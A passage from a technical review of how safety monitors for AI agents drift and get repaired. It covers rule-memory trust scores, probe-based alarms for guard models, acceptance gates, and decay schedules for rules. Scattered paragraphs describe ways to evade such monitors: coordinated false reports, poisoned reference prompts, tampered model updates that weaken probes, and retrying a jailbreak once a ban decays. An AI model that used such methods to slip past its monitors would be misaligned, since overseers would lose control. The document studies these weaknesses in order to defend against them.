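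*Compiled Memory* (2026) multiplies a rule's confidence by 0.7 after each contradiction, however much support the rule has. One contradiction lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.665 and sends the rule for review. This would catch the outdated code-sharing ban almost immediately, but a single mistaken report would also cast doubt on the backup ban. A team could instead give evidence less weight as it ages, as *Memoir* (2026) does for stored false alarms from code scanners.

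### Exemptions that nobody reports

All these methods depend on someone noticing when a rule is wrong, and users rarely report violations that the monitor missed. This problem doesn't appear in the simulation, where every mistake is reported. In a real company, the exemption for the build tool's log format would gain support from developers' complaints about false alarms, but almost no later reports would contradict it. Its score would stay high even after the company dropped the tool.

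Security teams have had this problem for years with handwritten rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examines nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of attack-detection rules. Maintainers added exemptions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of the exemptions were still in force after three years, and about half of the removals happened within the first six months. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exemptions persist because alerts prompt people to review a rule, and an exemption removes those alerts.

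Maintainers left exemptions in place for about as long as usual even when the rule was the collection's only defence against a type of attack. Many exemptions were also easy to exploit. Of those based on file paths, 64.1% would apply to any program that chose the right file name, without special access. A monitoring team could reduce this risk by giving every exemption an owner and a review date, whatever its trust score.

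### False reports and human approval

The noisy runs cover only one kind of bad report. Simulated users report a case only when the guard model has made a mistake, so flipping the label produces a false confirmation of the mistaken verdict. The simulation doesn't include complaints about correct verdicts, which real users also make, for instance when the backup ban delays their work.

Praise is unreliable too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user responded positively after a jailbreak worked. A system that treated this praise as a safety label would learn to allow the attack.

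Random errors are also much easier to outvote than coordinated ones. If a fifth of reports are wrong at random, five in a row will all be wrong about one time in 3,000. Five people working together can file five false reports in an afternoon, which is enough to activate a rule on a quiet day. Meta (2021) dealt with this on a larger scale when it removed a network of accounts in Vietnam that had coordinated false reports against activists and government critics.

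Honest reports can all contain the same mistake. Many of IBM's agents learned to keep requesting pages of results until one came back with fewer items than the page limit. They assumed the limit was 20, but the default was 5, so they stopped after the first page. The rule had strong support because the agents all made the same assumption. Jayaram and colleagues corrected it by hand, and the share of hard tasks completed rose from 66.7% to 73.0%. They say they would not run such a memory unattended without some signal of whether a rule is correct or recent. LiSA's contradictions provide part of that signal, but only for mistakes that users notice and report.

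Some production systems use reports only to start an investigation. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a separate program groups errors and drafts changes to the policy, but it can't alter labels, approve its own draft or change the live policy. Sangfor's system also waits for people to confirm a threat before it retrains the guard model. A coding monitor could use LiSA's counts the same way. A new rule would go to a reviewer after five supporting reports, and an old rule would go after a few recent contradictions. The reviewer could then check whether the company had changed its policy on sharing code, or whether several developers were just tired of asking permission to delete backups.

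## Detecting drift and testing each repair before accepting it

LiSA learns only from mistakes that somebody reports, while Piet and colleagues retrain their detector every week whether or not anything has changed. A team could instead watch for signs that its monitor is getting worse and collect labels only when those signs appear. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) built a system like this, called RCV, around guard models. RCV estimates how often a guard model's verdicts break the operator's policy, raises an alarm when the signs of error increase, and tests each repair before accepting it.

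### Estimating which verdicts are wrong

RCV keeps the guard model's weights unchanged and adds probes that read the model's internal activity just before it gives its verdict on a prompt and reply. Each probe is a logistic regression trained on prompt-reply pairs labelled under the operator's policy, and it estimates the probability that the verdict is right. If the estimate is below 50%, RCV reverses the verdict.

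This can work because a guard model is a fine-tuned language model, and its internal activity carries information that its verdict doesn't reflect. To test this, Sandoval and Topcu added a policy rule that counts a reply as a violation if it agrees to help with a harmful request, even if the reply contains nothing harmful. Two of the three guard models had never been trained on that rule. On one dataset, the probes raised detection of these violations to within 1.8 points of the level for familiar rules.

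GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, applied the written policy and supplied the labels. The table gives percentages before and after RCV's corrections.

| Guard model and dataset | Verdicts that follow the policy | Missed violations caught by RCV | Harmless pairs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4 → 92.6 | 70 | 4.9 → 8.0 |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6 → 93.2 | 38 | 12.0 → 6.7 |
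| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7 → 92.0 | 81 | 1.8 → 8.8 |
| LlamaGuard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3 → 94.3 | 35 | 4.1 → 2.6 |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2 → 94.5 | 29 | 3.8 → 2.6 |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8 → 93.3 | 55 | 0.5 → 2.8 |

The probes also learn the judge's mistakes. Agreement with human labels rose in four of the six cases, but WildGuard's agreement on WildGuardMix fell from 98.7% to 95.7%.

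### A separate probe for each verdict

A "safe" verdict is wrong only when it misses a violation, and an "unsafe" verdict is wrong only when it blocks something harmless. So signs of harm in a text make a "safe" verdict less likely to be right and an "unsafe" verdict more likely to be right. But a single linear probe has to give each sign the same weight for both verdicts.

Pooling the verdicts also distorts the probabilities. Suppose that among cases with a certain probe score, 90% of the verdicts are "safe" and 10% are "unsafe", and that 95% of the "safe" verdicts are right but only 40% of the "unsafe" ones are. Overall, 89.5% of the verdicts are right (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40%). A system that used this figure for every case would keep all the "unsafe" verdicts, although most of them are wrong.

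A team could correct this distortion by keeping one probe and converting its scores to probabilities separately for each verdict. But separate conversions can only rescale or reverse the whole score, so the probe still can't weigh the evidence differently for the two verdicts. Sandoval and Topcu tested both separate probes and separate conversions. Separate probes improved agreement with the policy in all 60 paired comparisons, by an average of 0.8 to 5.3 points depending on the guard model and dataset. Adding separate conversions changed those averages by less than 0.03 points.

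### An alarm that needs no labels

The probes' estimates also provide a warning. For each kind of verdict, RCV counts how many estimates fall below 50% and how many fall below 95%. The 95% count can reveal a loss of confidence before many verdicts need reversing.

Each of the four counts feeds a cumulative-sum test, a method from industrial quality control that adds up small pieces of evidence over time. Suppose 5% of estimates normally fall below 95%, and the team wants to detect a rise to 10%. Each low estimate adds ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.693, to a running score. Every other estimate adds ln(0.90/0.95), or −0.054. The score can't go below zero, and the alarm goes off at 5. For simplicity, this table updates the score after every hundred cases.

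| Low estimates per 100 cases | Change in score | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.67 | 0 |
| 8 | +0.57 | 0.57 |
| 4 | −2.42 | 0 |
| 10 | +2.07 | 2.07 |
| 9 | +1.32 | 3.38 |
| 11 | +2.81 | 6.20 (alarm) |

The single bad batch of eight soon stops mattering, but three bad batches in a row set off the alarm. Zhou and colleagues' test for outdated shortcuts works the same way. However, it needs checked answers, while RCV uses only the probes' estimates.

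A higher alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. *KAISEN* (2026) measured this trade-off for a cumulative-sum test for unequal errors between patient groups in clinical risk models. Doubling the threshold increased the average time between false alarms from 10 monitoring periods to 52, and the average delay before a real alarm from about 1,800 patients to 3,400.

Sandoval and Topcu tested their alarm on LlamaGuard 3 with English, single-turn exchanges from WildGuardMix. They left ten harm categories, including fraud and disinformation, out of the probes' training. In each run, they added one of these categories to ordinary traffic and raised its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 cases, with ten random seeds per category. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. By then, about 420 cases from the new category would already have gone through.

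RCV also gave false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without drift. A simpler alarm, which compared the guard model's scores with those from normal traffic, detected all 100 changes at a median share of 13.4% and gave no false alarms. RCV's alarm therefore comes a little earlier but is not clearly better. The probes' main advantage is that a team can refit them after the alarm without changing the guard model.

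### Changes that raise no alarm

The alarm is poorly suited to rare constraints. In the worked example, the running score tends to rise only when more than 7.2% of estimates are low. A category that makes up 0.1% of traffic can raise the share of low estimates from 5% to about 5.1% at most, so the coding monitor could forget its ban on deleting backups without triggering the alarm.

Separate alarms for different kinds of harm would help with somewhat more common categories. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tracks attacks on identity groups separately from overall changes in language, and this revealed shifts that the overall measure missed. The system then updates the moderation model's weights, which RCV does only as a last resort.

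A change of policy may not set off the alarm either. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, describe an earlier alarm that uses a second model to predict the first model's errors. Their false-alarm guarantee assumes that the second model doesn't start flagging more correct predictions as likely errors. They tested changes in the mix of cases and in how common each label was, and differences between US states and years. Like Ashrafee and colleagues' test, an alarm of this kind would miss a pure policy change because the cases themselves look no different. The team should therefore start an audit whenever someone edits the policy.

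### How the system repairs itself

RCV responds to an alarm in these steps:

1. It records the current mix of traffic and draws fresh cases in the same proportions.
2. People or a judge model label 300 cases. Some of these train new probes, and the rest calibrate their probabilities.
3. A gate, or acceptance test, checks the new version on 300 other labelled cases. Recall, the share of violations caught, may be at most 5 percentage points below its value before the drift. Over-blocking, the share of harmless cases blocked, may be at most 5 points above its earlier value.
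4. If the version fails, the team labels another 300 cases for fitting and tries again, up to four times in all.
5. If no version passes, the team fine-tunes the guard model and refits the probes.

Within this budget, 79 of the 100 episodes ended in an accepted repair, 64 of them on the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600, including the 300 for the gate.

Sandoval and Topcu then let the audit grow until the dataset ran out of suitable cases. This time 87 episodes passed, but extra labels don't explain the whole difference. Of the 21 episodes that had failed, 11 now passed, five of them with no more labels than the original budget allowed. Three episodes that had passed now failed. In those three and the five, the result seems to have depended on which cases the audit happened to draw.

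### What the gate requires

Only 44 of the 79 accepted repairs improved the probe's recall. Recall was unchanged in 27 and fell in eight, and the median change was a gain of 1.4 points. The rules allow repairs that don't improve recall, because the gate compares the new probe's performance with performance before the drift, not with that of the version it replaces.

In many episodes, the old probes may already have been good enough. Their median recall was 79.2% where a repair passed and 70.6% where none did. In the one episode whose exact limits Sandoval and Topcu give, recall had to be at least 76.05%. An old probe with the successful group's median recall would have met that requirement without repair. The figure of 79 in 100 therefore measures how often the system ended up within its limits, not how often refitting fixed something. To prove improvement, a team would also have to compare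 each repair with the old version.

The gate is also imprecise. Its 300 cases may include only about 50 violations, so each missed violation lowers recall by about two points. The standard error was 3 to 7 points, roughly as large as the tolerance. With a standard error of 5 points, a version that matches the old standard would fail about 16% of the time, and a version whose true recall is 10 points too low would pass about 16% of the time.

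The only test of fine-tuning used a disinformation episode in which the system had used all 3,720 available labels without producing a version that passed. Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the guard model on 480 of the labelled cases, repeating the training with five seeds, and then tested several versions on 2,820 cases. To pass, a version needed recall of at least 76.05% and over-blocking of no more than 6.9%.

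| Version | Recall | Over-blocking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard model | 76.4% | 4.7% | Passes |
| Original with refitted probes | 78.4% | 3.3% | Passes |
| Fine-tuned guard model | 80.3–85.2% | 6.5–8.5% | Fails in 4 of 5 runs |
| Fine-tuned with refitted probes | 79.2% | 3.3% | Passes in all 5 runs |

Fine-tuning improved recall but increased over-blocking, which the probes then reduced. However, the original guard model with refitted probes also passed. It had earlier failed a separate 300-case gate by one violation, catching 35 of 47 when it needed 36. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show fine-tuning was necessary. A gate with 300 violations instead of 47 would reduce the standard error from about 6 points to about 2, and that many labels may be worth collecting to avoid an unnecessary change to the guard model.

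### Standards that slip after each repair

Sandoval and Topcu also ran five longer tests in which one new category followed another. The system made as many as four repairs in a row, and each accepted version's gate score became the standard for the next. If a monitor started with 81% recall and lost the full 5 points each time, its recall could fall to 61% after four accepted repairs.

Two of these tests ended because the next category raised no alarm. By then, earlier attack categories made up 42.5% and 54.4% of the traffic that the system treated as normal. Without an alarm, nobody labelled any cases, so Sandoval and Topcu couldn't tell whether the new category was doing harm.

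Medical researchers call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a company that keeps submitting slightly altered versions of a diagnostic program. Each version was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. A gate that compared each version only with the last approved one allowed both measures to decline substantially. Comparing each version with all the earlier approved ones controlled the decline.

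This protection assumes that the population stays roughly the same. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the versions' relative performance kept changing, and the stricter gates worked poorly. Comparing versions of a monitor also requires current labels. A version that has correctly dropped the ban on sharing source code will look worse than its predecessors if approved uploads are still labeled as violations in the old test cases.

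### Fixed tests for rare constraints

The gate's cases follow current traffic, so a rare constraint may not appear among them. A category that makes up 0.1% of traffic supplies about two of the 2,000 cases that RCV uses to learn normal rates for its alarm. The 300-case gate contains an average of 0.3 cases from that category and has a 74% chance of containing none. Even if one case appears and the monitor misses it, recall falls by only about two points, well within the tolerance. SafeAnchor's safety test has the same weakness.

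Sandoval and Topcu report little about what happened to older categories after a repair. They set aside 1,290 cases that they never used for training or added to the traffic, but report results on them only after the single fine-tuning experiment. Depending on the training seed, four to eight cases changed from right to wrong and three to eight changed from wrong to right, for a net loss of at most four. This is reassuring about overall performance, but they don't break the results down by category.

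They report no such check for the 79 ordinary repairs. Those repairs left the guard model's weights unchanged, which limits the possible damage, but new probes can still reverse verdicts that used to be right.

A team can protect each durable constraint with its own fixed test set. For the ban on deleting backups, the set would include forbidden deletions across different commands and storage services, along with approved deletions that look similar. The team would keep these cases out of training and run them after every update, even if such deletions are rare in practice. A new version would have to pass every set separately, so better results on fraud couldn't make up for failing to enforce the backup ban.

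*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) supports this approach with an experiment that simulated an attacker who controls an update to the model that a probe reads. For one of three targeted harm categories, the attacker reduced detection in three of five runs without triggering either of two overall checks. A labelled test set covering all three categories caught all of these failures. The researchers added this test after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation on new attacks.

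A perfect score means more on a larger set. A monitor that misses 5% of violations has less than a 5% chance of catching 59 randomly chosen ones in a row, so a perfect score on 59 cases is good evidence that its miss rate is below 5%. Similar evidence for a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 cases, and few teams will have that many real backup deletions. A language model can write more, as in Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, but a perfect score then applies only to the kinds of deletion the model generated.

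Fixed tests need current labels too, so each set should list the rule it protects and who can change it. When the code-review contract starts, that person would relabel the approved uploads, and the set would test whether the monitor has learned the exception without forgetting the rest of the ban.

### When the guard model changes

RCV's probes depend on how a particular version of the guard model represents text. After fine-tuning, Sandoval and Topcu ran the stored examples through the new version and refitted both probes and their probability conversions. The alarm would also need new reference rates, because the old ones come from the old probes. A probe that reads the monitored agent's own activity would need the same updates whenever the agent changes.

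Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how well probes work when a team updates the model but leaves the probes unchanged. The study covered two language models, four kinds of probe and 12 updates. It used AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Fine-tuning lowered AUC by at least five points in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did so in about 2%. Probes for private information were the most fragile.

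Duan found that the information usually survived in a different form. Newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. A method that requires no labels also worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. It runs the same texts through the old and new models and learns a mapping from the new activity to the old, so the original probe still works.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary probes lost 8 to 10 AUC points after one model was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. But Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes trained on four base models remained useful, unchanged, on those models' successors. On one test set, though, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

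*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse failure. Simulated changes to a model's internal activity reduced a toxicity classifier to chance, while its average confidence fell by only 14%. The paper describes the change as a rotation of about one degree, but its noise formula typically changes each of at least 896 dimensions by 0.02, which amounts to a rotation of about 31 degrees. Real updates may be much smaller, but the result shows that a classifier's confidence is a poor test of whether it still works.

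AUC can also miss a serious problem, because it measures only the ranking of cases. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but more harmless cases cross the alarm threshold. Shire and Kim froze probes whose thresholds were set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying models. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUC changed by less than 0.6 points in every comparison.

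Realigning the internal activity, as Duan recommends, didn't reliably fix this. With one type of mapping, the false positive rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. Using stored harmless prompts to reset the threshold worked better. It returned the rate to its target in all nine comparisons from the study's first phase, without new labels.

The stored prompts need protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with carefully chosen harmful prompts, the reset threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful cases. Even with clean prompts, the reset only controls false alarms, so the team still has to run its fixed tests to check whether the updated monitor catches forbidden backup deletions.

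## Decay schedules set by hand and lifespans that are learned

An alarm for drift gives a team no reason to remove an exemption that has quietly outlived its purpose. The team could instead give every correction a lifespan when it enters the rule memory. Memory systems for AI agents often do this with exponential decay, in which an entry loses the same fraction of its weight in every equal period. The half-life is the time the weight takes to fall by half. If an entry starts with weight *w*₀ and has a half-life of *h* days, its weight after *t* days is

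*w*(*t*) = *w*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

With a half-life of 30 days, the weight falls to a half after one month, a quarter after two and an eighth after three.

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) uses this formula with a default half-life of 30 days. Springdrift is software that keeps a language-model agent running for weeks and stores facts for it. It reduces the confidence assigned to a fact only when the agent reads it and keeps the original record, so an operator can later change the half-life and recover the old confidence. Brady ran one agent for 23 days, which was too short to test the default because even a fact from the first day would have kept 59% of its confidence.

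Stabile and Zimuel (2026), in *DMF*, measure a memory's age by the number of newer messages instead of days. They argue that under calendar time, a user who pauses a conversation would return to faded memories even though nothing had happened in between. Their system, the Deterministic Memory Framework, scores each message from 0 to 1, mainly for how much information it carries. High-scoring messages fade more slowly, with half-lives from about 22 to 35 messages. Once a score drops below 0.05, the message moves from active memory to a searchable archive.

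One of the framework's sample messages is a user's instruction not to use external APIs. It starts at 0.68 and has a half-life of 30 messages, so it would fall below the 0.05 floor and leave active memory after about 113 newer messages. The framework gives constraints extra protection when memory exceeds its size limit, but none against the floor. A coding monitor that reads 1,000 commands a day would read 113 in less than three hours. A longer half-life would help, but the ban on deleting backups would still decay faster in a busy week than in a quiet one, even if none of the extra commands involved backups.

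### One half-life for every correction

Suppose the coding monitor's rule memory uses Springdrift's 30-day half-life and ignores any rule whose weight is below 0.2. Every new rule starts at a weight of 1 and, if unused, expires after 30 × log₂(1/0.2) days, which is just under 70. A fix meant for a two-week migration therefore stays about eight weeks too long, and a ban needed once a year disappears about 295 days before its next use.

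To keep that ban for a year, the team needs a half-life of at least 157 days (365 / log₂ 5 ≈ 365 / 2.32), but the two-week fix would then last a year too. No single half-life suits both, because the formula has no term for a correction's purpose.

Violations also come at irregular intervals. The backup ban applies about twice a year, and if those occasions come at random, the chance of a gap longer than *t* days is e^(−2*t*/365). The table applies this formula to several half-lives, assuming each use restores the rule's full weight.

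| Half-life | Unused correction expires after | Chance that the backup ban expires before its next use |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 14 days | 93% |
| 30 days | 70 days | 68% |
| 90 days | 209 days | 32% |
| 157 days | 365 days | 14% |
| 365 days | 848 days | 1% |

Reducing the risk to 1% takes a half-life of a year, and every abandoned fix then stays in force for more than two.

Some systems use other curves. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the Weibull curve, which can keep an entry's weight high for a while and then drop it quickly. The shape of the curve doesn't matter if the monitor uses the weight only to switch rules on and off, because any falling curve that crosses 0.2 on day 70 has the same effect as setting the rule to expire that day. *FadeMem* (2026) slows the decay of important entries, which would protect the backup ban only if it has already been identified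 as important.

The curve's shape does matter if the system ranks entries by weight, but ranking this way can make retrieval worse. Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, built a chatbot memory and tried ranking retrieved facts partly by their decayed weight. This made the right answer reachable 5.3 points less often, so they now use decay only to decide which facts stay in working memory.

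Tests of decay usually report an average over many questions, which would barely change if the system lost one rare fact. In *Selective Forgetting*, Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026) scored each item in memory using a 90-day half-life since last access and three other measures, including how often the system had used the item and how many others it was connected to. Removing the lowest-scoring 9.8% of 27,021 items reduced correct answers from 30.0% to 28.4% over 500 questions, a drop that could be due to chance. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which forgetting curves cut performance substantially, and warns that simple rules can discard important information that rarely comes up.

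### When use renews a rule

Many systems restart an entry's decay each time they use it, on the assumption that useful entries will be used again. *MemArchitect* (2026) borrows a schedule from flashcard software, in which recalling an item just before it fades extends its life the most. Edogun and colleagues use a simpler formula, in which each retrieval resets a fact's weight to 1 and multiplies its decay rate by e^(−0.15), or about 0.86. An ordinary fact that is never retrieved leaves working memory after 46 turns of conversation, while one retrieved ten times stays for 206 turns after the last retrieval.

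This formula would give the coding monitor's corrections the wrong lifespans. After two uses, the backup ban would last 62 turns. The exemption for the build tool's log format gets a hundred uses on its first day, so it would last about 150 million turns. At 1,000 commands a day, it would stay in force for about 400 years after the company dropped the tool. Edogun and colleagues designed the formula for conversations, and a team could cap how much repeated use extends a correction's lifespan. If each use only restarted the decay, with a 30-day half-life, the exemption would expire 70 days after the tool's last log, which is a good result.

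The outdated ban on sharing source code would do much worse, even if each use only restarted its decay. Every time the monitor wrongly flags an approved upload, it uses the ban and renews it, so the ban would stay at full strength for as long as the wrong flags continued.

A rule can also fade because it works. Suppose the coding agent learns that the monitor blocks backup deletions and stops attempting them. The ban then expires after 70 days without use, and a new version of the agent runs short of disk space and deletes a backup. Nobody appears to have tested this argument on a real monitor, and its strength depends on what counts as use. If the monitor retrieves the ban whenever the agent touches a backup folder, ordinary approved work might be enough to keep it alive. An attacker who knows the schedule could also exploit it by waiting ten weeks to retry a blocked jailbreak.

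Tests can distort the record of use. Edogun and colleagues note that asking their memory 1,985 test questions would renew every fact it retrieved, so they ran the tests on a read-only store. A monitoring team that regularly runs a fixed test set for each rule should do the same, or the tests would renew every rule they cover, including abandoned ones.

Edogun and colleagues set the decay rate to zero for facts about who the user is. They describe this as a policy decision rather than a measurement. A monitoring team could exempt its durable constraints from decay in the same way.

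There seems to be no published test of timed decay on safety rules. The closest experiments study compaction, in which an agent summarizes its earlier context to save space. *Governance Decay* (2026) built a benchmark that presents the same risky situation with the policy intact, summarized, missing or pinned (protected from summarizing). *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested ten ways of shortening 50 agent configurations containing 622 constraints. A summarizer that couldn't distinguish safety rules from other text shortened both at the same rate. Pinning preserved the constraints unless a classifier failed to recognize them or they no longer fit in the available space. These results support exempting safety rules, but they don't estimate how much a decay schedule would lose, because compaction loses rules by rewriting them.

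### Learning how long each fact should last

A team could also train a model to choose a separate lifespan for each item. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, tried this with facts about users. An assistant should forget what someone had for breakfast within a day or so, but remember for years that they work as a teacher. The facts are stored in a language model's weights, in a LoRA adapter with 32 columns. The system works as follows:

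1. A router assigns each kind of fact to two of the 32 columns, which allows 496 different pairs.
2. A small network, the controller, looks at the new fact, the user's history and what the columns already hold. It decides whether to store the fact, how many training steps to spend on it and which lifespan to give it.
3. As time passes, each column shrinks. After Δ*t* days, its weights are multiplied by e^(−Δ*t*/τ), where τ is the lifespan setting from the latest fact stored there.
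4. When someone asks a question, a second adapter reads the relevant columns. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trained it beforehand to give the stored answer if the trace is strong and "Unknown" if it is weak.

The controller chooses τ from 25, 100, 400, 1,600 and 20,000 days, which correspond to half-lives from 17 days to 38 years. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh picked these five values themselves, so the controller learns only which one to use.

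The language model Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote 909 histories of imaginary users, each covering about two to four years. Every fact in them is labeled with how long it stays true. The controller was trained to imitate an "oracle", a hand-configured procedure with access to those labels. The test used 15 new users and 4,584 questions. Some questions came while a fact was valid and others after it had expired, when the right answer was "Unknown".

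For comparison, the researchers tested two methods designed to prevent forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to important weights, and PCGrad removes conflicts between gradients, much as A-GEM does. PCGrad answered 82% of questions about valid facts correctly, but both methods scored 0.00 on expired ones. Adding the same decay rate to everything changed accuracy by less than 0.01. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh explain that these methods spread every memory over the same weights, so no memory can have its own lifespan.

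The table gives accuracy from 0 to 1. The overall score is the average across five classes of fact. The table omits two of them, recurring routines and facts with a medium lifespan.

| System | Overall | Long-lived facts | Facts that get revised | Very short-lived facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCGrad | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Text store with a memory manager | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Text store with a trained manager | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
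| Learned controller | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Learned controller, perfect routing | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Same, with one lifespan for everything | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Oracle | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The last three rows give the clearest evidence for separate lifespans, because they all use the same kind of memory. Forcing one lifespan on every fact cut the overall score from 0.60 to 0.48. With a single lifespan, the system recognized only 9% of the time that a very short-lived fact had expired.

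Storing facts in weights brought little advantage by itself. A text store with a trained manager scored 0.55, nearly the same as the controller's 0.56. Given the true lifespans, the text store reached 0.64, about level with the oracle. A much larger model with the same information reached 0.82. Knowing how long each fact should last seems to matter more than where the system keeps it, which is encouraging for teams that store their rules as text.

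The controller did worst on long-lived facts, the ones that most resemble durable constraints, scoring 0.40 against 0.60 for PCGrad. It was good at detecting when such a fact had expired, but it recalled the fact only 34% of the time while it was still true.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trace this mainly to shared columns. Suppose a lasting fact occupies columns 3 and 7 with τ set to 20,000, and a passing fact later goes into columns 7 and 12 with τ set to 25. After 70 days, column 3 still has 99.7% of its strength, but column 7, which is half of the lasting fact's storage, has only 6%. If the router chose pairs at random, each later kind of fact would have about a one-in-eight chance of sharing a column with the lasting one. After twenty such kinds, the chance of at least one overlap would be 93%.

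Always keeping the longer lifespan raised recall of lasting facts by about 13 points, but short-lived facts then stopped expiring and the overall score fell to 0.45. Giving lasting facts 32 columns of their own worked better. With perfect routing, recall of those facts rose from 33% to 70%, but the system recognized only 67% of expired facts, down from 81%. With learned routing, recall rose from 34% to 75%, but recognition of expired facts fell from 78% to 27%. The extra columns doubled the storage to 22 megabytes per user. The better recall would justify these drawbacks for a monitor's permanent bans, which aren't supposed to expire.

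A fact's content alone explained only about a third of the variation in how long it would last (R² = 0.36). The same kind of fact can be permanent for one user and temporary for another. Content was still the controller's most useful input. Removing it lowered the score from 0.60 to 0.47, while removing the user's history lowered it to 0.58. The test data used placeholders such as "FRUIT_4" instead of specific names, so real text might contain more clues.

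Monitor corrections have the same problem, since no one could have predicted from the text of the code-sharing ban the contract that would end it. The controller also learned from hundreds of invented histories in which every fact was labeled with its true lifespan. A monitoring team has no such labels for its past corrections and would have to wait years to collect them.

### Forgetting too early and too late

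Any schedule will sometimes delete a correction too early or keep it too long, so it matters which mistake does more harm. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, measured both. Language models answered questions using about ten stored statements, some of them outdated. The system deleted statements labeled "outdated" before the model saw them. Vinayaka then corrupted a growing share of the labels.

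Deletion raised accuracy by 19 to 23 points on three models when the labels were perfect, but lowered it by about 18 points when half the labels were wrong. In another test, on one model, Vinayaka introduced errors that kept outdated statements separately from errors that removed current ones. With 40% of the relevant labels wrong, deletion still raised accuracy by 10.7 points under the first kind of error but lowered it by 3.3 points under the second. The 3.3-point drop could be chance, but the 14-point difference between the two results is too large to be.

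For a monitor, the imbalance is probably greater when the rule is a ban, because users complain about false alarms but rarely about missed violations. The reverse is true for an exemption, since losing it causes false alarms and keeping it too long lets violations through. So it would make sense to let exemptions expire by default and keep bans until someone removes them.

Keeping every ban forever also has a drawback. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave AI agents six short memories from earlier work. One was a ban on repeating a certain discount, which had been withdrawn in a newer record that the agents could look up. Each agent could check the records behind two memories before deciding. Agents rarely checked the ban, apparently because it seemed settled, and in the main experiment they followed the withdrawn ban in 77% of cases.

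When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks to show the agents the ban's current record, correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Showing the date of the latest record beside each memory barely changed what the agents checked. But a one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that limit an action the agent is considering raised correct decisions by 89 points in a related test. These were business decisions with no safety rules involved, but human reviewers with time to recheck only a few rules a month could use the same principle. They would start with the bans that are blocking work now, and would soon reach the one on sharing source code. They would need a separate list for exemptions, because exemptions don't block anything.

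Deleting an entry when new evidence contradicts it avoids having to guess a lifespan in advance. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which memories that only added facts did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed, while removing the contradicted entries kept accuracy up. This method keeps the backup ban in place however many months pass without incident. However, it also keeps the log exemption after the build tool is retired, because the tool's retirement doesn't contradict the exemption. Approved uploads to the code-review service contradict only part of the code-sharing ban, so deleting the whole rule would permit leaks to everyone else.

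### Discounting old evidence

A system that counts evidence for its rules can give old reports less weight, but LiSA gives a report from last year the same weight as one from yesterday. Under Kim and colleagues' trust formula, a rule with 20 supporting reports and no contradictions stays active until the ninth contradiction. If each report instead lost half its weight every 90 days, the 20 supporting reports would count as 10 after three months, and the third contradiction in quick succession would retire the rule. After six months they would count as 5, and one contradiction would be enough.

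Unfortunately, this discount also applies when no reports arrive. After about seven months without one, the 20 supports count as only 4, too few to pass LiSA's test. The rule then becomes inactive even though nobody has contradicted it, as it would under a decay schedule.

A team can avoid this by applying the discount only when a new report about the same rule arrives. If each new report multiplies the earlier counts by 0.9, 50 supports in a row have a combined value of about 10. The second consecutive contradiction would then retire the rule, compared with the 28th in LiSA. A year without reports would change nothing. This is Stabile and Zimuel's idea of counting events instead of days, except that each rule has its own count, so unrelated traffic doesn't age it. The discount also makes the rule more sensitive to mistaken reports, since two of them could remove the backup ban. For durable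 constraints, the second contradiction should send the rule to a reviewer instead of switching it off.

### Review before deletion

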